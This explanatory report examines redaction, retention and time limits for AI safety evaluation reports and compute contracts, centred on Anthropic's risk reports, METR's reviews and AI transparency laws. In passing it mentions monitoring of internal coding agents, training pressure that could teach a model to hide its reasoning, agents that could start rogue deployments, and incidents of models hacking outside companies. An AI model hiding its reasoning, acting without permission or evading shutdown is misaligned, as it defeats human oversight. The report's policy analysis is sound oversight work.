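# Time limits on the confidentiality of AI safety evaluations and training-compute contracts

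## What is time-limited confidentiality, and which documents does it concern?

In February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, published a 104-page report on the catastrophic risks its systems might pose. All that remains of one appendix is its number and the words "Appendix redacted". In a footnote to the *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gives public safety as the reason for the redaction but no date for publishing the appendix.

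Under time-limited confidentiality, a document, or part of it, stays secret for a while and then becomes public. Governments have used such arrangements for state papers for decades. This report considers how they might work for two kinds of document that AI companies, their suppliers and their outside examiners now keep partly secret: reports on the safety of AI models and contracts for the computing power that trains them.

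The confidentiality period is the time during which the public cannot read all or part of a document. A redaction is the removal of particular passages or figures from a document before its author publishes the rest. The author keeps the full text, called the unredacted version, and may give a regulator, a reviewer or a court interim access, which lets them read it during the confidentiality period.

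A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. This definition sets no end date, so a trade secret lasts as long as both conditions hold. Training data is a typical example. Anthropic (2025) asked a court to black out the parts of a hearing transcript that named its datasets and described their sources and contents, arguing that its approach to acquiring data was among its most closely guarded trade secrets.

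A retention period is the time for which somebody must keep a document. It differs from a confidentiality period because a duty to keep a document does not include a duty to publish it. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out its rules for catastrophic risk, Anthropic plans to gather and maintain logs of all its critical AI development work, but it commits to publishing only the noteworthy findings and can keep the logs themselves private indefinitely. In August 2026, members of the US Congress wrote to Anthropic about three incidents in which its models had hacked outside companies. In the letter, published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), they complained that Anthropic had disclosed some information but had not yet released the relevant logs.

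### Safety evaluation reports

A safety evaluation report is any report on what an AI model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards work. The best-known type is the system card, which a developer publishes alongside a new model to report the results of tests for useful and dangerous abilities.

A risk report is a broader document in which a developer argues, with evidence, how much danger its models pose. Anthropic's covers the whole company, including models that only its staff use. The February edition deals with four dangers: sabotage by AI models, automated research that moves too fast to control, known chemical and biological weapons, and new chemical and biological weapons. For each, the company describes how the harm could happen, what its models can do, what protections it has in place and how much risk it thinks remains. Some of the published detail is specific. For example,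 an AI system that monitors coding work inside Anthropic raises about 10,000 flags a week. Software then filters out common false alarms, and a researcher reads summaries of the rest and about 20 full transcripts. Anthropic expects to publish a new edition every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes a subsection on redaction under changes to company policy.

In an external review, an outside body examines the developer's evidence, often including unpublished material. A typical review contains a list of that evidence, the reviewer's own measurements and a judgement on the developer's conclusions. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). METR's reviewers read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, along with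 a draft of the company's internal critique of the report. Reviewers may also publish a redaction summary, which states whether the developer removed material and whether the reviewer's conclusions depend on it. The summary in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, is a single sentence stating that, except where the report notes otherwise, no further redacted information was important to the conclusions.

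Government bodies also test models. The AAIMES Network, an international group of public AI testing bodies, has proposed minimum contents for reports by both public and private evaluators. The network's *What information should AI evaluators share?* lists the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits and statistical uncertainty of the results, and any conflict of interest. The last type of document is the incident report, which a developer or an authority writes after something has gone wrong. It should cover what the model did, whose systems it affected, when the developer noticed and what has changed since.

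### Compute contracts

A compute contract is an agreement to buy, rent or reserve computing capacity for training or running AI models. Four types matter here.

| Agreement | What the customer gets | What a typical example contains |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud reservation | A guaranteed share of a provider's machines for a set time | Type and number of chips, start date, price, minimum payment whether or not the customer uses the capacity, remedies for late delivery or breakdowns |
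| Equipment lease | Use of chips and servers that another company owns | List of equipment, rent, length of the lease, responsibility for loss and repair, any option to buy at the end |
| Data-centre lease | A building, or part of one, with power and cooling | Address, electrical capacity, rent, date on which power becomes available, options to extend |
| Publicly funded computing | Machines, or hours on machines, that a government pays for | Price, technical specification, acceptance tests, rules on who may use the machines and for how much of the time |

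The sensitive parts of such a contract are the figures. Much of the rest, such as the clauses on notices and governing law, is of little interest to outsiders. A competitor can use the number of chips and the delivery date to estimate how large a model the customer could train and when. The supplier's other customers can use the price to decide what discount to ask for. The same figures would help a regulator or researcher estimate how fast AI development is about to move. Parts of some contracts become public, for instance through the filings companies make when they sell shares.

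Anthropic lists contractual obligations to third parties among its legal reasons for redacting a risk report. A confidentiality clause in a supply contract can therefore lead to a redaction in a safety report, and if the clause has no end date, the redaction may not have one either.

### How a confidentiality period ends

The simplest way to end secrecy is a fixed term. *Executive Order 13526*, which President Obama signed in December 2009, applied one to US state secrets. With some exceptions, classified records of permanent historical value were to be declassified on 31 December, 25 years after the year they were created, whether or not anyone had reviewed them. The main advantage of a fixed term is that everybody can calculate the end date in advance. Its weakness is that a secret may still be dangerous on that date, or may have stopped being dangerous twenty years earlier.

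Confidentiality can end with a trigger event, such as the developer releasing or retiring the model, an engineer patching the flaw, or the contract ending. A trigger event fits the reason for secrecy much better than a fixed date does, provided the event happens. It can be delayed, since a developer can keep an old model in service for years and the parties to a contract can extend it.

A confidentiality rule can combine a time limit with a release triggered by an event. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts the results of biological safety tests into three tiers: public, open to trusted experts only, and private. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* places details of how to exploit a specific model in the private tier, but the holders may share them more widely once the developer has patched the flaw, or after a preset time such as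 12 months. The time limit would allow wider sharing even if the flaw is never fixed and can still be exploited. The Forum does not explain how to choose between the two conditions.

Under periodic review, somebody decides at intervals whether to keep a document secret. Review can take account of facts that nobody foresaw when the secrecy began, but it takes staff time, and the reviewer is often the body that wanted the secrecy. Obama's order included periodic review. The White House's summary, *Classified National Security Information*, explains that agencies had to re-examine the guides that tell officials what to classify. The order also provided for reviews on request, if the requester described a document precisely enough for the agency to find it. Anthropic could review its earlier redactions in a similar way each time it issues a new risk report, which happens at least twice a year.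 The company's policy calls for each report to look back at changed safeguards, past deployment decisions and missed goals, but does not list earlier redactions.

All three methods have a default rule that settles what happens if nobody acts. Under a US regulation on classified information, which the website CustomsMobile reproduces, information becomes declassified (loses its secrecy marking) when a set date or event arrives, unless the responsible official extends that date or event. This default is called automatic expiry. An extension is called a renewal, and the holder of the secret must usually give reasons for it.

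Company redactions, by contrast, remain until someone decides to lift them. Anthropic undertakes to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly, but its policy sets no date for lifting one. The Frontier Model Forum's 12-month term is closer to a time limit, but holders "may" share the details afterwards and are not required to. Sharing them "more widely" could also mean sharing them only with a circle of trusted experts. For the public, the default rule probably matters more than the length of the term, because a 12-month secret that somebody must choose to release could outlast a 25-year secret that expires automatically.

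### Reasons for secrecy and for disclosure

Those who withhold information usually give one of four reasons: misuse, security, competition or candour.

Misuse is the most serious reason for confidentiality. To test whether a model can help build a weapon, evaluators may need questions and answers about how to build one, and the AAIMES Network holds that such datasets cannot safely be made public. Records of successful jailbreaks, the tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards, are also unsafe to publish because they would give attackers step-by-step instructions. The strength of this reason depends on what the test found. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some experts want more openness overall when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, since there is then less to misuse and outsiders need the details to check the claim.

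Security here means the developer's own defences. Anthropic's February report lists ten controls that protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The company removed some text next to one control, a rule that a second employee must approve access.

One reason for confidentiality is competition, which covers trade secrets and anything else that would help a rival. In the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it had cut commercially sensitive text where no public benefit justified revealing it, so the company itself judged the public benefit. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

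The argument from candour is that people speak and write more frankly when they do not expect their words to be published. An engineer who doubts a safety test may tell a reviewer so in private but not on the record. Anthropic's policy does not list candour among its grounds, which are legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy, although the company says the list is not exhaustive.

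If evaluators publish their test questions, the questions can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well because they have already seen them. The AAIMES Network therefore recommends holding back a large share of the questions. This reason for confidentiality lasts only until the test goes out of use, so a trigger event is a suitable way to end it.

A label such as "public safety" doesn't indicate how long information should stay confidential, because it could refer to a flaw that engineers will fix next month or to a weapons recipe that will be dangerous for decades.

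The main reason for disclosure is that outsiders can check what a developer claims. Even simple results need context, because scores alone don't show how uncertain they are. The AAIMES Network gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its true score on similar questions could plausibly lie anywhere between 74% and 89%, so a rival that scores 87 is not clearly better. Outside checks can also lead to a different conclusion. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR saw a private version of the August report and other unpublished data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks were low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review appeared almost twelve weeks after the report.

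Disclosure also lets others learn from mistakes. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic revealed in the August report that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, a total of 133 million chats. Any developer that uses contractors can now look for the same gap in its own systems.

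Investors and the public also have decisions to make by particular dates. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares on the stock market in November 2026. Buyers have good reason to ask about safety failures and long-term commitments to pay for computing power. Legislators need much the same facts to decide whether to regulate, and so far they have got most of them from the companies themselves. A report published after the share sale or the vote can still be useful to historians, but it comes too late to inform either decision.

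Members of the public can sometimes force disclosure through a freedom-of-information law, which gives people the right to request records that a public body holds. The body must release them unless an exemption applies. Common exemptions protect national security, trade secrets, personal privacy and internal deliberation. The US Freedom of Information Act of 1966 is one example, and many other countries have similar laws. These laws generally don't cover a private company's own files, so they apply to a safety report or compute contract only once a public body holds a copy. They also don't usually set a date for release. Somebody has to know or guess that the document exists, request it, and perhaps request it again some years later, when the reason for the first refusal may have lapsed.

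## What do AI companies and outside evaluators keep out of public safety reports?

On 5 November 2026 METR published an assessment of Anthropic that included its conclusions in full but left out most of its best evidence. METR wanted to learn whether AI was speeding up AI research at the company, by how much, and whether anything was likely to slow it down. When a developer's models improve faster, it has less time to notice dangerous new abilities and prepare for them. Answering these questions depends on the records that AI companies guard most closely, such as those showing how efficiently they train their models.

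### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, according to the magazine Mother Jones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of the data they saw in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The data included test scores for unreleased models, historical figures on training efficiency and computing power, headcounts, spending on AI agents and internal staff surveys. The researchers also held about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic judged relevant information too sensitive to show METR.

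METR then wrote a full report of about 100 pages and submitted it to Anthropic. In exchange for the access, Anthropic could redact anything in the report that was not already public. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its own findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR set out these terms in its redaction summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German.

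Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the public version contains METR's conclusions but only some of the support for them. METR estimates that in October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main published support is an index that combines scores on many tests. It has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI but considers that figure very uncertain, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

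Anthropic left some facts in the public version that a company might be expected to hide. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models by codename, with the month each finished training. The public version also includes informal polls in which staff who used the best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae notes that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's speed-up does not carry over to a whole company. Newspapers still reported the twelvefold figure, while most of the evidence that METR trusted more was missing from the public version.

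Leaving out the analysis of bottlenecks is more serious. A bottleneck here is a shortage of data, computing power or new ideas that would slow progress, and whether one is coming is probably the most important thing to know about the next year. METR reported seeing no evidence of significant bottlenecks in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, because its view had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion, so readers can't see what changed METR's view or judge whether more data might have changed it again.

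METR's report includes a table of the important pieces of evidence, showing which ones METR could and could not discuss. However, Anthropic redacted the detailed description of the data METR had received, leaving only a summary, and METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what was in them.

### The dispute over the redactions

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive. He also said that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR.

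In its earlier sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic cited only misuse and commercial sensitivity as reasons for redactions. Under the newer roadmap argument, keeping a secret from competitors is itself a safety measure. That may well be true, but it is hard for outsiders to test because a redaction that protects only the company's lead would look the same.

How much the details would help others depends on what they already know. Later in November, OpenAI published data on how AI was speeding up its own research, and Mother Jones describes that data as richer than METR's report on Anthropic. On a similar measure, OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress. So at least one close rival was willing to publish more. This doesn't prove that Anthropic could have done the same, because a company that has sped up only a little has less know-how to protect.

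METR objected that, given what is at stake, the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit it together, and the METR team disagreed internally. A second group of experts might therefore have drawn a different conclusion from the same hundred pages. Relying on one trusted reader would have lost little if the evidence had all pointed one way.

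People on opposite sides of the debate about AI progress wanted more information. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic of runaway AI progress who wrote that the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who is among the most alarmed, agreed that the debate urgently needs far more and far better evidence. Mowshowitz, who also expects rapid acceleration, would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get a report at all. He also backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress should subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could give legislators interim access to the full report even if the public version never changed.

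Critics also doubted whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. The magazine reports that one co-author received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR's updated conflict-of-interest policy would now require someone with such an offer to leave the project. No METR employee held shares in Anthropic at the time, though METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. METR takes no payment from the companies for its work, but they give it access to models and free usage.

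These ties matter more when readers can't check the evidence themselves. Still, METR did publish findings that were awkward for Anthropic. After reading the private version of the August risk report, it concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", which readers of the public version alone could not have established. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes the finding.

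Disputes like this are likely to recur, because evaluators often need information that a company considers crucial intellectual property to judge the risk. A person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and AI companies described this problem to Reuters, in a story CNA published as *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic has since agreed to narrower rights to redact what METR staff working inside the company publish.

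### Earlier reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reporting three times between October 2025 and May 2026. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. The May review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, covered one part of the company-wide report from February. The table lists these reviews alongside the November assessment.

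| Date and subject | What the public could not see | Reviewer's published view of the secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Short technical passages and Anthropic's answers to a checklist | Redactions justified on balance |
| March 2026, sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Five passages | No verdict in the executive summary |
| May 2026, automated research | Internal tests, monitoring data and the details of a staff survey | Not assessed |
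| November 2026, acceleration of AI research | Most of the most informative evidence | Public must rely on the reviewer more than is ideal |

The October 2025 review had the most careful procedure for judging redactions. Anthropic gave METR the report with and without its planned redactions and asked METR to comment publicly on what kind of material had been removed, whether the stated reasons were good, whether the redactions fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether any of them affected METR's disagreements with the report. The redacted passages covered how Anthropic filters training data, how it trains its models, how one generation differs from the next, and the state of some internal research. Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, and METR confirmed this, so readers could be fairly sure that the unmarked text was complete.

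METR thought the missing details would plausibly help competitors and that publishing them would do little for safety or transparency, and might even do harm. Two redactions did affect its assessment. One was an estimate of how much more "effective compute" (the computation needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms) had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. The other concerned the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. At METR's suggestion, the public report included the fact that Anthropic had shared the compute estimate with METR, but not the number itself. METR could not directly verify the number.

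METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, and the answers remain unpublished. One item was whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is doing. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic checked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Before METR's review came out, Anthropic had published information on the subject in the system card for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Private questioning therefore led Anthropic to correct a mistake, and some information on a sensitive subject became public within about two months because Anthropic chose to release it.

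The other answers were only lightly checked. METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had spoken to only one by the time of publication. That person's account contained no substantial inconsistencies. An outside reviewer who has read the unredacted version has not necessarily verified its contents.

METR used a similar checklist when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, later told a reader online that the published evaluation had left out details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report for OpenAI. He wrote that none of this had affected METR's conclusions or tone.

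For the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic planned to ask every reviewer, internal and external, whether the redactions were appropriate. It also let its technical staff in general read the removed text. METR's executive summary mentions the redactions in its account of Anthropic's argument but, unlike the October summary, does not state whether they were justified. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said it would have been less confident if people had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents.

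The May review shows that a report can withhold a lot without visible redactions. Anthropic did not ask for comment on specific redactions, but its argument rested largely on unpublished evidence, mainly a survey of 16 staff. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could, with modest extra tooling, replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Five people first gave higher answers, and Anthropic followed up with them. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

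Anthropic told METR privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR judged the published sentence inaccurate and expected the company to correct it. METR also reviewed the report as it stood before any correction and explained the differences between the two reviews in an appendix, so the episode is on record. But METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the underlying material. Readers can see where a company has redacted a passage, but they may not know to ask for evidence that it never put into the report.

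During this pilot, Anthropic could also veto publication of METR's entire review. It did not use the veto or redact anything, and METR hoped to limit such powers to redactions in future. The veto was less dangerous because Anthropic had allowed METR to tell people throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if it never appeared.

METR accepted the main conclusion in May even though it found the report's own evidence inadequate. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports that the model was automating research in dangerous fields. Public use can therefore make up for some secret evidence over time, but not for models that a company keeps to itself, which were central to the November assessment.

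### The Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026 METR published its *Frontier Risk Report*, which assessed whether AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

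Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, along with unpublished information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which unpublished facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report and sent the four companies a draft a week before publication. None of them could block the report, which was an improvement on the veto in the May review of Anthropic.

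Until a company in METR's pilot approved the use of its unpublished information, it could withdraw without anyone announcing it. Readers therefore cannot know whether a fifth company joined, disliked what METR was finding and dropped out. This was probably the most worrying term of the pilot, because it could hide a company's participation as well as the evidence.

The companies could also redact or anonymise any unpublished information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, a judgment it admits was subjective. Several interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without any note. A good deal of text could therefore be missing despite the report's reassuring one-sentence summary of redactions, and readers can't see where, whereas in Anthropic's 2025 report they could.

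METR held some things back itself. Its work depends on good relations with the companies, and it acknowledges that this affected which redactions it contested. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. An expiry date on confidentiality would not undo this kind of restraint, because there is no removed passage to release.

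### Secrecy inside the evaluator

Outside evaluators have to keep information confidential to get access to AI companies' secrets. METR's confidentiality policy, which it described in February 2026, sorts information into six levels, from public to shared only with a small group inside the organisation. Only the researchers working on an unreleased model know which company made it, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". METR also warns staff against confirming that it lacks access to a model, because enough denials would reveal by elimination which models it does have access to.

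The policy also allows staff to comment publicly on AI companies only on the basis of public information. For example, they may point out that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends, but outside official communications they should avoid claiming that no company's model comes close to managing a given task. As a result, some of the people who know most about unreleased models can't use that knowledge in public debate.

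Staff label documents and chat channels with these levels. METR's description includes no rule for lowering a level after a certain time. METR expects to publish much of its own methods, tasks and software eventually, but it makes no such prediction about what companies tell it.

All this material needs protection for as long as it stays secret, so a shorter confidentiality period would leave evaluators with less to guard. METR's *Updates* page mentions two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

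### Dates for later release

The October 2025 review contains no promise to release what Anthropic removed, and no release date. None of METR's four points concerned how long a redaction should last. METR judged the redactions justified as of October 2025, and the review has no provision for reassessing them. Both that review and the May 2026 review mention a mutual nondisclosure agreement without giving its duration. If the agreement expires, that would at most leave METR free to publish the removed material, without requiring anyone to do so.

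METR's redaction summary for the November assessment gives no release date for the redacted passages either. McCandlish came closest to offering one when he wrote that Anthropic was "continuing to assess the pros and cons". He also promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its progress, but that would not restore the passages missing from METR's report. METR tentatively plans a similar exercise for late 2026, according to the executive summary of the *Frontier Risk Report*. That would be a natural time to publish what the companies held back the first time, although METR does not propose this in the summary.

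The Frontier Model Forum's three-tier scheme for biological safety tests is the only arrangement that gives a specific length of time. Its example is a 12-month wait before details in the private tier are shared more widely. Developers also leave some details of their safeguards out of public documents so that those details don't end up in search indexes or the training data of later models.

A middle tier like the Forum's, open only to trusted experts, might have helped in November. METR complained that too few people could examine ambiguous evidence, and such experts could have examined it without Anthropic publishing a roadmap. But it would be hard to find people who understand the material and have no ties to a competitor.

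The 12-month term is harder to apply to training methods. It suits a flaw that engineers can fix, but a training method has nothing to fix, so only the passage of time could end the secrecy. If Anthropic now makes two years' worth of progress in one, its training methods probably go out of date sooner than they used to, which favors a short term. McCandlish's roadmap argument favors a longer one, because a developer two years behind could still learn from old methods.

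## What do AI laws let developers redact, and for how long?

Anthropic redacted METR's November assessment under a private agreement between the two organisations. AI safety laws apply to other documents, mainly those that a developer must publish itself or send to a government. California's law is in force and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, while the European Union has a binding act and a voluntary code. In the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act would move much of this regulation from the states to the federal government, and Anthropic has circulated a draft of its own. None of these rules sets a date for making redacted passages public, but most set a date after which the developer may destroy them.

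### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Because the law requires only summaries, a developer can withhold most of its evidence without redacting anything.

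A developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It doesn't need anyone's approval. In the published version it must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". A company could therefore argue that even a description would reveal the secret. METR found this to be true of some of Anthropic's redactions in November.

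SB 53 requires the developer to keep the redacted information for five years, but it does not state when that period begins or require the developer to publish the information before deleting it. If the period begins when the redacted document is published, which seems the natural reading, a company that redacted passages from its framework in January 2026 could delete those passages in January 2031, even if the models they describe were still in use.

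Other documents go to the state but not to the public. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 15 days. SB 53 indefinitely exempts these summaries and incident reports, along with whistleblower reports, from the state's public-records law. From January 2027, the office will send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, security or public safety.

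The legislature justified the exemption by finding that publishing these reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The second reason no longer applies once the developer and the authorities have dealt with the incident, but the exemption continues.

SB 53 has no clause allowing the state to demand the unredacted framework. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, had one, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. According to the summary in LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*, the bill would have required a developer to keep an unredacted copy of its safety protocol for as long as the model was available plus five years, and to give the Attorney General access to it.

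### New York's RAISE Act

New York passed stronger rules, then weakened them before they took effect. The governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the resulting amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The December version of New York's RAISE Act required a large developer to keep an unredacted copy of its safety protocol for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). The state's Attorney General and homeland security division could obtain unredacted versions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) also lists an annual independent audit with a published summary.

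The amendment repealed all this and replaced it with a text modelled closely on California's. The version published by the New York State Senate has the same grounds for redaction, the same duty to describe and justify each redaction, and the same five-year retention period with no stated starting point. For a model that stays in service for three years, the minimum retention period falls from about eight years to five. The amendment also removed the clause on access to unredacted versions. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that third-party audits and whistleblower protections were removed too.

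Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. These reports are exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law, even if the office passes them to another agency. The law also exempts assessments of the risks posed by internal use of models, but the exemption mistakenly cites section 1421 instead of section 1422, which contains the duty to submit them. A court would probably treat this as a drafting error, but someone seeking the assessments could still argue that the exemption doesn't cover them.

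Unlike California's law, the amended law allows the new office to consider further reporting or publication requirements, including for information that emerges after a critical safety incident. Without waiting for the legislature, the office could use this power to require a developer to publish an incident report once the fault is fixed, or to release a redacted passage after a set number of years. Whether such a rule could override the statutory right to redact is untested.

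### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

In the European Union, developers give most of their safety documentation to the regulator and a summary to the public. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". These developers must give their documentation to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them, on request, but the Act does not require them to publish a safety report.

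Article 78 of the Act covers information that authorities obtain. Everyone involved in applying the Act must protect trade secrets and confidential business information, including source code, as well as public security and the conduct of investigations. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for their work, and they must delete it as soon as they no longer need it.

This arrangement protects companies well, but the regulator deletes its copy once it is no longer needed, whereas a state archive can eventually open papers to historians when they are no longer sensitive. Article 78 sets no end to the duty of confidentiality. Elsewhere, EU law puts a 30-year limit on many refusals to release official documents, and its case law presumes that business information is no longer secret after five years, but neither rule allows anyone to obtain a copy that the authority has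 already deleted.

The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out the details for developers. Signing the code is voluntary, and companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories give the AI Office unredacted copies of their safety framework and a report on each model. They publish summaries of these documents only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove sensitive commercial information from the summaries, along with anything that would weaken their safety or security measures. The summaries must still include a high-level account of the risk assessment's results and of the protections in place. Developers need not publish a summary for a model that qualifies under the code as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one.

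The EU code's chapter does not require developers to mark or justify each removal, so Californians should find it easier than Europeans to see where something is missing. The EU code is stricter on retention. Signatories keep their documentation for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, which is twice California's period and has a clear starting point. They keep records of serious incidents for at least five years from the date of the incident or the record, whichever is later. The AI Office can ask for these files, but the end of either period does not trigger their publication.

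### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees, and the bill was still in committee in September. The sponsors' summary, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), names SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law as the targets of a clause that would stop states from imposing new obligations of this kind. The Act's secrecy rules could therefore matter more than any state's.

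The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require every frontier developer to publish a report on each new model. The bill permits redactions on California's grounds and adds another, protecting the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". This ground could be very broad, because risk-prevention mechanisms are the main subject of a safety framework. This part of the bill also lacks California's requirement that a redaction be "necessary".

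In other respects the bill is stricter than the state laws. The developer must describe and justify its redactions, even when the explanation might itself be sensitive. It must keep the removed information for at least five years from publication, whereas SB 53 does not say when its five-year period starts. It must also send the unredacted version to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, without being asked.

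The bill lets a developer delay its public report on a model if, for reasons of security or national security, it releases the model only to customers who have agreed to confidentiality. The developer must give the Under Secretary the report immediately and publish it when it first releases the model without that condition. In 2026, Anthropic similarly gave a limited set of partners access to its Mythos-class models before making them generally available in June, according to a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, reprinted by Mowshowitz. If Anthropic had bound those partners to confidentiality, a rule like this would have let it withhold its report until June. The rule's weakness is that it sets no time limit, so a developer that never makes a model generally available never has to publish the report.

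Developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, with revenue above $50 million, must also hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow their own frameworks. The auditor can see all unredacted versions but may have to read them on the company's premises without taking notes. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. It must keep the full report for as long as "a frontier model of such developer is deployed", plus five years. Read literally, this means any of its frontier models, so a company that always has one deployed could never discard an audit report.

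The bill has conflicting rules on whether the Under Secretary may read these audits unredacted, which the committees would need to resolve. One clause gives the Under Secretary and the US Attorney General access only to a redacted copy, but the general rule on redactions requires the developer to send the Under Secretary the unredacted version of whatever it publishes.

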